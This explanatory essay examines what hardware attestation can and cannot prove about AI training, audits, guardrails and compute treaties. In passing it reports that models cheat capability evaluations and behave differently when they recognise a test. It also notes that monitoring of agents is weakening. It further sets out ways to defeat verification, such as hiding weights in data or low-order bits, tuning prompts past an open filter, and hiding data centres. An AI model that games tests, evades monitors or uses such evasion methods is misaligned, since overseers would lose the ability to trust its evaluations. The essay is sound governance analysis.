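Suppose a developer has trained a model on forbidden data and wants an attestation report that makes it look compliant. The developer gives the finished weights to an approved training program as its starting point and sets the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, to zero. The program reads a harmless dataset and outputs the same weights. The report correctly links those weights to the approved program and the harmless dataset. It also contains hashes of the starting weights and the settings, but a verifier who sees only the hashes cannot tell that the learning rate was zero.

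Requiring a random starting point blocks this version. But the developer can still hide the finished weights in the training data, as in FLOP laundering, and include a processing step that unpacks them. Training code contains many steps that reformat data, so this one may not stand out.

A program can also hide a model in its output. Suppose the declared model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, and the program stores other data in the last two bits of each weight. That gives it 2 gigabytes, enough for a second model with a billion 16-bit weights. The last two bits make little difference to the declared model's answers, so it would still work, and a verifier who tested it would find nothing wrong.

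The verifier could insist on a standard training program that it has read in full, but large developers write their own training code, change it constantly and treat it as a trade secret. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to deceive such checks is an unsolved problem, as is verifying a workload's code despite deliberate obfuscation. Compute accounting can help, because unpacking finished weights takes far fewer operations than the declared training would.

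### Repeating part of the run

A verifier can ask for a record of the training run and repeat some of it, instead of relying on the developer's chips to report training accurately. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it produced the snapshots. Scher and Thiergart later estimated that this kind of proof was one to three years away.

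Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out a set of checks. The developer hands over a transcript with the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The transcript has to meet two conditions:

- *Faithfulness.* Training on the reported data really does lead from each checkpoint to the next.
- *Uniqueness.* The developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights.

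To test faithfulness, the verifier takes a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, so the verifier calculates an error by dividing the distance between them by the distance the weights moved. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both versions and the results are 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The verifier accepts the stretch if the error is below a set limit. A looser limit rejects fewer honest developers but lets more cheating through.

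Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues looked for a check that needs less. They found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that the effect fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. With a sample of 1 percent, the new checks take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training, not counting any parts of the training that the verifier repeats.

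They tried the checks mainly on GPT-2, with 18 checkpoints, against four kinds of false transcript:

| What the developer does | What reveals it | What may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data | Combinations with other tricks |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the latest data | Combinations with other tricks |
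| Trains on extra, unreported data | Repeating the affected stretch | Modest amounts of data in a few stretches |
| Reports data that it did not use | Too little memory of the reported data | The exact share left out, unless the verifier repeats the stretch |

Extra data is the hardest to catch, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of text the verifier has never seen. If a developer added data in one of the 18 stretches of training and the verifier repeated two at random, the chance of picking the right one would be 11 percent. Large additions make the weights move further than usual, which helps the verifier choose which stretches to repeat. In one experiment, adding 5 percent computer code to a stretch of ordinary web text produced a visible spike in that movement.

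Uniqueness needs a different defence. A dishonest developer could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or select and arrange data so that training moves towards it. Choi and colleagues prevent this by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. A seed s, the number that starts a random-number generator, determines both:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

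Here d₁ to dₐ are the records in the dataset, and r is a short number the developer may choose so that it can try several runs. Changing one letter in one record changes the seed, which changes the order of the whole dataset. The developer can't design records to suit a particular moment in training, because it doesn't know when each record will come up until it has fixed them all.

This defence requires the developer to finalise the data before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the data doesn't exist yet. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it. They offer a version for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch, but each batch must be large enough that the developer can't try every order of its records. Five records have only 120 possible orders, while 20 have more than 10¹⁸. Even with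 large batches of a model's attempts, the verifier would need evidence that the model produced them and that nobody fabricated them. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so this limitation affects an important part of current practice.

Later work has not removed the difficulties. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact replay is hard in training systems built for speed, that cryptographic proofs still take too much computation for routine use on large models, and that hardware attestation is an "important but incomplete trust boundary". Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a time of about 15 minutes to check a cryptographic proof of one training step for a small image classifier. At that rate, checking the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months.

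*SciCheck* tests whether the record looks like one a genuine run would produce, instead of looking for a correct result. Developers post their dataset, architecture and procedure before training, and a separate model evaluates the snapshots afterwards. The verifier has to choose thresholds that trade off rejecting genuine runs against missing cheats.

Attestation and repeating part of the training can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. If chips sign checkpoints as they save them, a developer can't invent checkpoints later, at least as long as the signing keys stay secret. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, which few companies would accept. Gloria Z suggests repeating the chosen parts of the training in a second confidential virtual machine, which could keep the data and model private. But a signed checkpoint shows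 only that a chip held certain weights at a certain time, so the verifier still has to repeat some of the training to find out how those weights were produced.

### Proving that nobody used a dataset

Millet writes that AICert lets companies prove that a model "wasn't trained on copyrighted, biased, or non-consensual personal data". Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* repeats the claim, but adds that AICert does not audit the data and that others have to inspect it. Without that inspection, a certificate with correct hashes and signatures could still tie the weights to a dataset that contains pirated novels, so the claim on its own is an overclaim.

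Publishing the hashes of all of a model's training files and noting that the forbidden ones are missing also does not prove that the forbidden text was left out, because adding a space to a pirated novel changes the file's hash. Somebody has to search the text itself, and the result depends on what counts as a match. A search for runs of 50 identical words would catch a copied chapter but miss a translation, a close paraphrase or a summary written by another model.

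A program in a TEE could do the search without revealing the dataset to outsiders. PAL\*M already attests to statistics about a dataset in a similar way. The signed result would show that a specific program found no matches in a dataset identified by its hash. No program can determine copyright status or consent from the text alone, because they depend on who owns the work or whom the data describes, and on what that person agreed to.

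The evidence also has to cover every earlier stage of training. AICert's proof of concept covers only fine-tuning, so its certificate leaves out the original model's training. In PAL\*M's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was further trained on about 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Even a perfect search of those examples would show nothing about the vast body of text Meta had used to build the model. Researchers had generated the Alpaca examples with an OpenAI model, so it would be false to claim that no other company's model had played a part.

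To support a claim that a model contains nothing from a forbidden dataset, a developer would need:

- an unbroken chain of attested runs back to random weights, as for a compute total;
- a review showing that the programs read nothing except the data they hashed;
- a search of all that data under a stated definition of a match;
- records of where any machine-written data came from, and similar evidence for the models that wrote it.

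Nobody has done this for a frontier model, and the last requirement is especially hard to meet because the public web now contains a great deal of machine-written text. Testing the finished model is not a substitute. Choi and colleagues state that their method misses small additions of data and cannot yet detect copyright violations. A model may also have learned from a book without being able to repeat any of it.

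The task is easier when the data has never left its owner's control. A hospital can encrypt patient records so that only an approved program in a TEE can read them, and approve only programs that can't store the records or send them elsewhere. If the platform premises hold, the TEE doesn't leak its secrets and the code review was sound, no training program receives the records from that service. The hospital doesn't have to inspect the company's training runs, but it does have to make sure the company can't get another copy of the records. Authors and publishers can't protect books this way once copies are on the public web.

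## The claim that attestation shows a model is safe

A hospital may know exactly which model answers its questions and still not know whether the model is safe. Developers usually support a claim of safety with test results. An auditor, or the developer itself, gives the model a set of prompts and counts the bad answers. A TEE can run such a test and sign the score, which makes it tempting to treat the signature as proof of safety. That conclusion depends on a chain of six steps:

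| Step | What attestation adds | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran as written | The identity of the program that ran | The platform premises, and somebody who has read the program |
| The score is authentic | A signature tying the score to the program, the model and the questions | A program that works out the score itself |
| The test measures the danger | Nothing | Evidence that bad scores go with real harm |
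| The tested model is the deployed one | Hashes to compare | Attested serving, with the same instructions and settings |
| The model behaves in use as it did under test | Nothing | Observation of the model in use |
| So the model is safe | Nothing | A decision about how much harm is acceptable |

### An audit inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* describes a protocol that starts with a secret test of a model and ends with a user's conversation with it. The provider won't hand over the model, the auditor shows the test only to a regulator, and the user wants to know that the auditor tested the model they are talking to. The protocol runs three programs in turn, each in its own TEE.

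1. *Prepare.* This step is optional. The provider encrypts the model M to a key that the TEE has attested. The TEE compresses M into a smaller version, M_q, signs the hashes of both and returns M_q to the provider.
2. *Audit.* The provider uploads M_q and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, all encrypted. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the TEE, and releases a single score R.
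3. *Use.* A new TEE downloads the earlier records and loads the model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match them. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R.

The first two programs publish their signed records in a public registry, which ends up holding two links:

H(M) → H(M_q)

H(M_q), H(test code and questions) → R

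A user who gets an answer from M_q can look up the model's hash to find its score and the hash of the test that produced the score. A provider can't attach the score to another model or accidentally deploy the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that an auditor had tested the model that was driving at the time of an accident.

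The registry protects the score R only if the hardware signs it together with the hashes. The paper's text describes this, but in its audit pseudocode the hardware signs only the two hashes, and R is published separately. This is probably a slip, but a registry built exactly from the pseudocode would let somebody change a score without invalidating any signature.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs and have limited memory, so they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that stores each weight in 4 bits. They compared it with a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. Each version answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (messages from real chatbot users).

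| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By the prices in *Attestable Audits*, an attested audit cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure fits an ordinary CPU server, at $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, and the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as that server. Most of the expense comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues, who used such a GPU for the Gemini tests, cite an NVIDIA estimate of less than 5 percent.

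### How much 500 prompts can show

The 2.4 percent toxicity rate came from 12 toxic answers in 500. If the prompts are a random sample of the messages that users send, the standard error of the rate is

√(0.024 × 0.976 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method because the count is small, runs from 1.4 to 4.1 percent. Signing the score does nothing to narrow that interval. The same 4-bit model scored 2.0 and 1.7 percent on two ordinary servers, a difference that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model chooses words. A service that received a million similar messages a day could expect anywhere from 14,000 to 41,000 toxic answers.

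A small test can also miss a rare danger. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 10,000, the chance that 500 random prompts will produce no such answer is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Sampling error matters more when a rule turns the score into a pass or a fail. If a regulator required a toxicity rate below 3 percent, a model with a true rate of 3.5 percent would pass a test of 500 prompts about 24 percent of the time. If the developer submitted four slightly different versions of that model, and their results were independent, at least one would pass about two times in three. The developer could then publish the record for that version with a valid signature.

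Developers do sometimes publish only their best results. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, who found that one leading laboratory had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* does not guarantee that every score reaches the registry, because its threat model excludes attacks that block communication, so a host could cut the connection when it expected an unwelcome result. Requiring every audit to be registered before it starts would reveal missing scores, much as a secure counter reveals missing workload certificates.

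### Does the test measure the danger?

Two of the three benchmarks in the prototype have little to do with safety. A model that answers exam questions well and writes good summaries may be more useful without being safer. The third benchmark measures toxicity, and its score depends on a small language model that labels each answer as toxic or not. If that classifier misses polite instructions for hurting someone, the attested score will not count them as toxic.

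The Gemini tests used more relevant questions. The AILuminate prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so hardware evidence could at most cover the answers, not the staff's judgments. Trask and colleagues describe how they ran the test but publish no scores. The pilot therefore provides evidence about a procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

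Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to judge. Members of the public see only a hash of the test in the registry, so they can't tell whether it contains 500 rigorous questions or 500 trivial ones. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, so the public depends on the regulator's judgement. An auditor could publish a sample of the questions, or release all of them once it has replaced them.

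A model can also get a good score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute has detected models trying to cheat in its capability evaluations, and expects that its detector misses some attempts. An attested test with an exploitable flaw would run exactly as written, and the hardware would sign the score the model got by exploiting the flaw.

### What "compliant" would require

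According to its abstract, *Attestable Audits* enables users to verify that they are interacting with "a compliant AI model". But the audit program doesn't check results against any standard. It signs and publishes whatever result it gets, whether the toxicity rate is 2.4 percent or 90 percent. Users can verify only that the model's score is authentic and which test produced it.

Calling the model compliant also requires, at least, a rule that sets a limit for that score and a decision by someone with authority that the test is the right one for the rule. A regulator could supply both by publishing the hash of an approved test with a limit. The serving program could then refuse to load a model that exceeded the limit, and users could verify that the model had met it. Calling the model "compliant" without naming a rule would still be too broad, because most AI laws also contain duties that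 no benchmark covers, such as keeping records or reporting accidents.

Claims like this tend to get stronger as other people repeat them. *Attestable Audits* claims to address verification challenges in AI governance, while its abstract on the conference website claims to solve them. Jin and colleagues are careful about the limits of their own guardrail paper, but they write that attestable audits ensure a model has "provably passed security audits". The attestable audits protocol has no pass mark, and the prototype did not include a security test.

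### A compressed model standing in for the original

Some TEEs cannot hold a large model, so the preparation step compresses the model M into M_q for the audit. According to Schnabl and colleagues, a provider can then deploy M itself and offer the audit of M_q as "a valid approximation". The signed record shows that a known program compressed M into M_q. Whether M behaves like M_q is an empirical question that the paper's results leave open.

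The original and compressed models scored 7.5 percentage points apart on MMLU. With 500 questions each, chance would rarely produce so large a gap, although the runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. The toxicity rates look much closer, but they are based on just 12 and 13 toxic answers. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, an auditor would need about 940 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the original was twice as toxic as the compressed model.

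Schnabl and colleagues also compared three levels of compression outside the enclave, and suggest that compression may have minimal effect on toxicity. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. These counts are consistent with a minimal effect, but too small to rule out a substantial one.

Compression tends to make a model less capable, and the direction of this error matters most for dangerous knowledge. If the 500 questions had been about making a nerve agent instead of general knowledge, the compressed model would have answered fewer correctly than the original, and the audit would have understated the original's danger.

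This is easy to overlook because the protocol gives users of M a record that shows M's hash next to R, a score that came from a 4-bit copy of M. The record could label R as the copy's score, but it would be better to audit the version that users get. GPUs with confidential computing now make that practical for models that fit on one machine.

### A safety filter with a certificate

A developer can also attest to a safety measure that runs while the model is in use. Jin and colleagues call their version proof-of-guardrail. A measured, open-source program contains a safety filter and passes every input, answer and tool call through it. The developer then loads a private AI agent into the same TEE. The hardware does not measure the agent, so the developer can keep the agent's instructions secret. A user who asks for proof gets a signed report that the filter ran.

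The system caught every instance of tampering that Jin and colleagues simulated. Running the filters and the agent inside the TEE made them 25 to 38 percent slower, which the researchers consider acceptable for a chatbot. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, though this was 18.5 times the price of the small server that would otherwise have been enough.

The filter performed much worse than the attestation. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, on ToxicChat, and it caught 54% of the unsafe items (a recall of 0.54). The 46% it missed would each come with a valid proof, because the filter did run and approve them. A user can't tell them apart from safe answers by checking the signature.

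The filter still helps. If 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, then at the measured rates it stops 27 of them and lets 23 through, along with about 846 of the 950 safe answers. The unsafe share of what users see falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent, but the filter also blocks more than 100 harmless answers. A developer could honestly advertise proof that it runs a filter that removes about half of the unsafe content in a published test. But Jin and colleagues warn that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

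Because the filter is open source, a malicious developer can test wordings on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice while presenting a valid proof. The agent might also find a bug in the measured program and switch the filter off from inside the TEE. To make this harder, Jin and colleagues recommend letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code.

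Two details of the prototype narrow the claim further. The program reached Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the measurement identified the code that called the filter but not the filter's weights. And in one version, built for a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data included the agent's answer but not the user's question. In the demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. If the developer can choose which answers to pass on, they could show this user a signed "Yes, that is a sensible plan" that the agent gave in reply to a harmless question about a household budget.

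### From the test to ordinary use

A matching hash shows that the tested and deployed weights are the same, if the serving program checks them. None of the four large providers that Ansari examined offers customers attested answers, so most users cannot make the comparison. But even identical weights can behave differently when the rest of the system changes. In the toxicity test, Schnabl and colleagues told Llama that it was a helpful assistant and limited each answer to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A company could deploy the same weights with instructions to play a character who ignores all rules, and allow answers of any length, and the hash of the weights would still match the audited one. To rule this out, the serving program would have to fix the model's instructions, settings and tools, and include them in the measurement.

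Real use also differs from testing. Users hold long conversations, upload documents and sometimes spend hours trying to get round a model's restrictions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks that behaviour under test reliably predicts behaviour in deployment. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which UK AISI calls a key issue for evaluations. Attestation cannot detect this, because a model that behaves well only when tested has the same weights, and so the same hash, in testing and in deployment.

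Monitoring models in use can supply some of the missing evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. Attestation could show that such a monitor was running, as it can for a filter, but not how much the monitor catches. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

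### Cheating that attested tests prevent

Attested tests are useful because parties to an audit can cheat. A developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's ordinary interface sends the company every question in readable form and has to rely on its promise not to keep them. With a TEE, AVERI could use AILuminate prompts that no model had processed and, if the protection held, use them again.

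A developer can also give the auditor a safer model than the one it sells, or report a better score than the auditor measured. The signed record exposes an altered score, and it exposes a substitute model if somebody compares that model's hash with the deployed model's. The developer benefits too, because the auditor never holds a copy of the weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has given an outside evaluator readable weights of a frontier model to protect a benchmark. Without a TEE, a test that keeps both the questions and the weights secret may not happen.

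These protections are weaker when one of the parties owns the hardware, as Google did in the Gemini tests, because an owner can attempt the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their guarantees. An evaluator who wanted protection from Google would be safer running the test on a third company's machines. The design in *Double Blind Evals* makes this technically possible, because it gives the party that launches the TEE no special power except to turn it off.

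An attested test helps most when a regulator doubts that the developer reported its test honestly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the report is honest, an 80 percent chance that the test measures the danger, and an 80 percent chance that the model will behave in use as it did under test. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent. An attested test that raised the first figure to 98 percent would bring the total to about 63 percent. Raising the first figure to 100 percent would add only about one more point, so the regulator would then do better to spend its money on improving the test and watching the model in use.

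## The claim that attestation shows compliance with a treaty

The overclaim is "Every declared data centre passes attestation, so the country is complying." A state that signs a treaty on AI makes a promise about the whole country, so it would have to show that every large computer on its territory kept to the rules, including any it had never declared. That is a broader claim than a company makes when it attests a safety test, which covers one model.

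Ansari wrote in April 2026 that international proposals to control AI compute were at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, so the claim is about a hypothetical treaty. The official rules that refer to compute, such as the EU's AI Act, are narrower and rely on developers' own figures. An October 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

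Researchers and advocacy groups have written the more detailed proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include checks built into the chips. The four are MIRI's draft treaty, the survey by Scher and Thiergart, the paper by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. None of the four relies on chips alone. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, the Oxford report also proposes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices outside the chips, satellites, power monitoring and whistleblower protection.

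### Four things a verifier has to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this approach to AI as four tasks, which cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

| Task | Question | What attestation adds | What else the verifier needs |
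|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the declared work happen as described? | Signed records of the program, model and data | The platform premises, and a review of the code |
| Rules | Does the declared work obey the treaty? | Signed results of an agreed test | A test that measures the right thing |
| Known sites | Do declared data centres also do undeclared work? | Signed counts of workloads, if the chips have to make them | An independent total of chips and hours |
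| Hidden sites | Are there data centres that nobody declared? | Nothing | Chip tracking, inspections, satellites and informants |

Attestation cannot help find hidden sites, because it provides evidence only about chips that report. Suppose a country declares 50 data centres and all of them pass. The reports would be the same if it also had an undeclared 51st.

Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty's verification is only about as strong as its weakest task, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. Suppose the verifier would catch 95 percent of false descriptions, 90 percent of broken rules, 80 percent of undeclared work at known sites and 20 percent of hidden sites. A cheating state would build a hidden site and have an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. If better attestation raised the other three figures to 99 percent, the state's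 chance would still be 80 percent. A state might also spread a violation over several tasks, for example by running half of a forbidden project at a known site and half at a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

Some treaties would not need all four tasks. If states' only promise were to run certain workloads, such as an agreed safety test on each declared model, the verifier would need to check only that the declared work happened as described. Attestation could do much of that checking. A ban is harder to verify, because the verifier has to rule out the forbidden work everywhere.

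Chip designers could build in the offline licensing described earlier, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless unless it sent in its workload records. But the licensing lock has to withstand tampering by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory, and chips already in use lack it. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would still have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older data centres, by other means.

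### How small a hidden site could be

Whether a verifier could find a hidden data centre depends on its size, and the size a cheating state needs depends on the treaty's threshold. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Among the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one sets its strict threshold at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach these thresholds if each H100 continuously performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

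| Hidden H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 116 days | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
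| 100,000 | A very large facility using about 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

Real runs would take perhaps twice as long, but the pattern would be the same. To break the treaty within a few months, a hidden site would need roughly 100,000 chips under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only a container of chips under MIRI's limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centres of about 10,000 H100s, which use around 10 megawatts. They rely on one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the world that use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s. If a state hides a site, they cannot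 rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than published research suggests.

They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds fall. They expect thresholds to fall because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities. The low limit in MIRI's draft would therefore be the hardest to verify, but a high limit might no longer prevent the danger.

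Counting chips is more promising than looking for buildings. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but it has located facilities holding only about 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is still high, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days.

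New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search a state for hidden chips only once, when it joined the treaty.

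People who work on a secret project may also report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting many of the staff who built and maintained the data centres. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 10 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could restrict a violation to a small, closely watched group, and that automation may reduce the number of people needed.

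### Whether the rule serves the aim

A verifier who completed all four tasks perfectly would know that a state had obeyed the treaty's technical rules. But those rules might not address the danger that led to the treaty, and Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate, unsolved question. Chips might one day measure whether a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it could help terrorists build a weapon.

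Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to make a model more capable without exceeding a training compute threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. A developer can also transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or let a model use far more compute on each answer. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP. A state trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes it with another 10²³, and then uses thousands of chips to let it reason for hours about each question. Total training compute is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the limit, and every attestation report is accurate. The state has complied with the treaty but may still have a dangerous system.

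A fixed limit also weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that took 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. Baker and colleagues think verification can let governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread, but they don't expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. They recommend reviewing thresholds regularly and using cautious ones where nobody can yet define the dangerous activity precisely.

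### When the prover is a state

A state is harder to check than a company, partly because it can control the buildings that house the chips and so attack the chips physically. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a state can also practise attacks in private on its own copy of the verification equipment.

A state may also have influence over a chip vendor. Gloria Z considers the vendors' keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept, because whoever controls them can forge reports. Nearly all of the attestation hardware discussed so far comes from American companies. Huawei, in China, is among the chip designers that Baker and colleagues list as having built or announced a form of confidential computing. The problem looks different depending on whose chips are in whose data centre:

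| Data centre | Chips | Who could misuse the vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | China could press the vendor to sign false reports that satisfy American inspectors |
| American | American | The US could do the same to Chinese inspectors |
| Chinese | American | China could not easily get false reports from the vendor, but it might fear a hidden function that leaks its secrets |

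If both countries use their own chips, neither has good reason to believe the other's reports. Exchanging chips would reduce concern about forgery by the vendor but increase concern about espionage. It would also put the state being checked at risk of false accusations, because anyone who can use a key to sign a false report of compliance can also use it to sign a false report of a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to deal with a vendor that one side distrusts. The parties could revoke the vendor's authority to sign firmware updates. They could create reference values together by starting the approved software in an environment that both accept. Inspectors could also take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could work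 on many at once. A match would show only that the factory had built the published design, so somebody would also have to check the design for hidden functions.

Cankaya is much more pessimistic and cites research in which engineers changed how a chip behaved by altering its chemical doping, without adding any circuits. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal this change. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

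### The record of chip security

Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. The figure is hard to interpret on its own because a technology that many people examine will have more known flaws than one that nobody examines, and vendors can patch some of them. How closely outsiders examine the chips may matter more. Intel found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered that year internally, and NVIDIA offered no rewards to outsiders who reported flaws. Researchers interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products.

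There is also evidence that start-up protection can improve. People often broke it on iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. Apple could improve the hardware as well as the software because it sold new phones every year, whereas a treaty has to deal with the chips that already exist.

The earlier $120 billion estimate for replacing insecure chips covers only about as many data centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023. At the same price of $30,000 each, replacing all the chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

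Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this thousands of times would be implausibly expensive. On this view, tampering only needs to leave marks that inspectors can find later, as the IAEA expects of its seals. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect every chip.

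The comparison with circuit editing may understate the risk from cheaper attacks. Researchers extracted a key from older Intel servers in under 45 minutes by attaching equipment to the memory, without opening the processor. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 servers. At 45 minutes each, one team working around the clock could attack them all in 39 days. Newer servers may take longer, and inspectors might notice the work, but the cost would not deter a state.

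### What rival states could rely on

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what to build. Baker and colleagues include security features in AI chips as one of six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The verifier may distrust the chips' maker or owner |
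| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Tapping every chip would require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and separate computers repeat samples of the work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | Few people may know of a violation |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
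| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they already do | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

They see chips as potentially the most precise of these, because verifiers using the other layers have to infer from outside what a chip did. They also think chips have the worst security problems, because the same device does the work and reports on it. A separate monitoring device can be simpler, and its designers can put security before speed.

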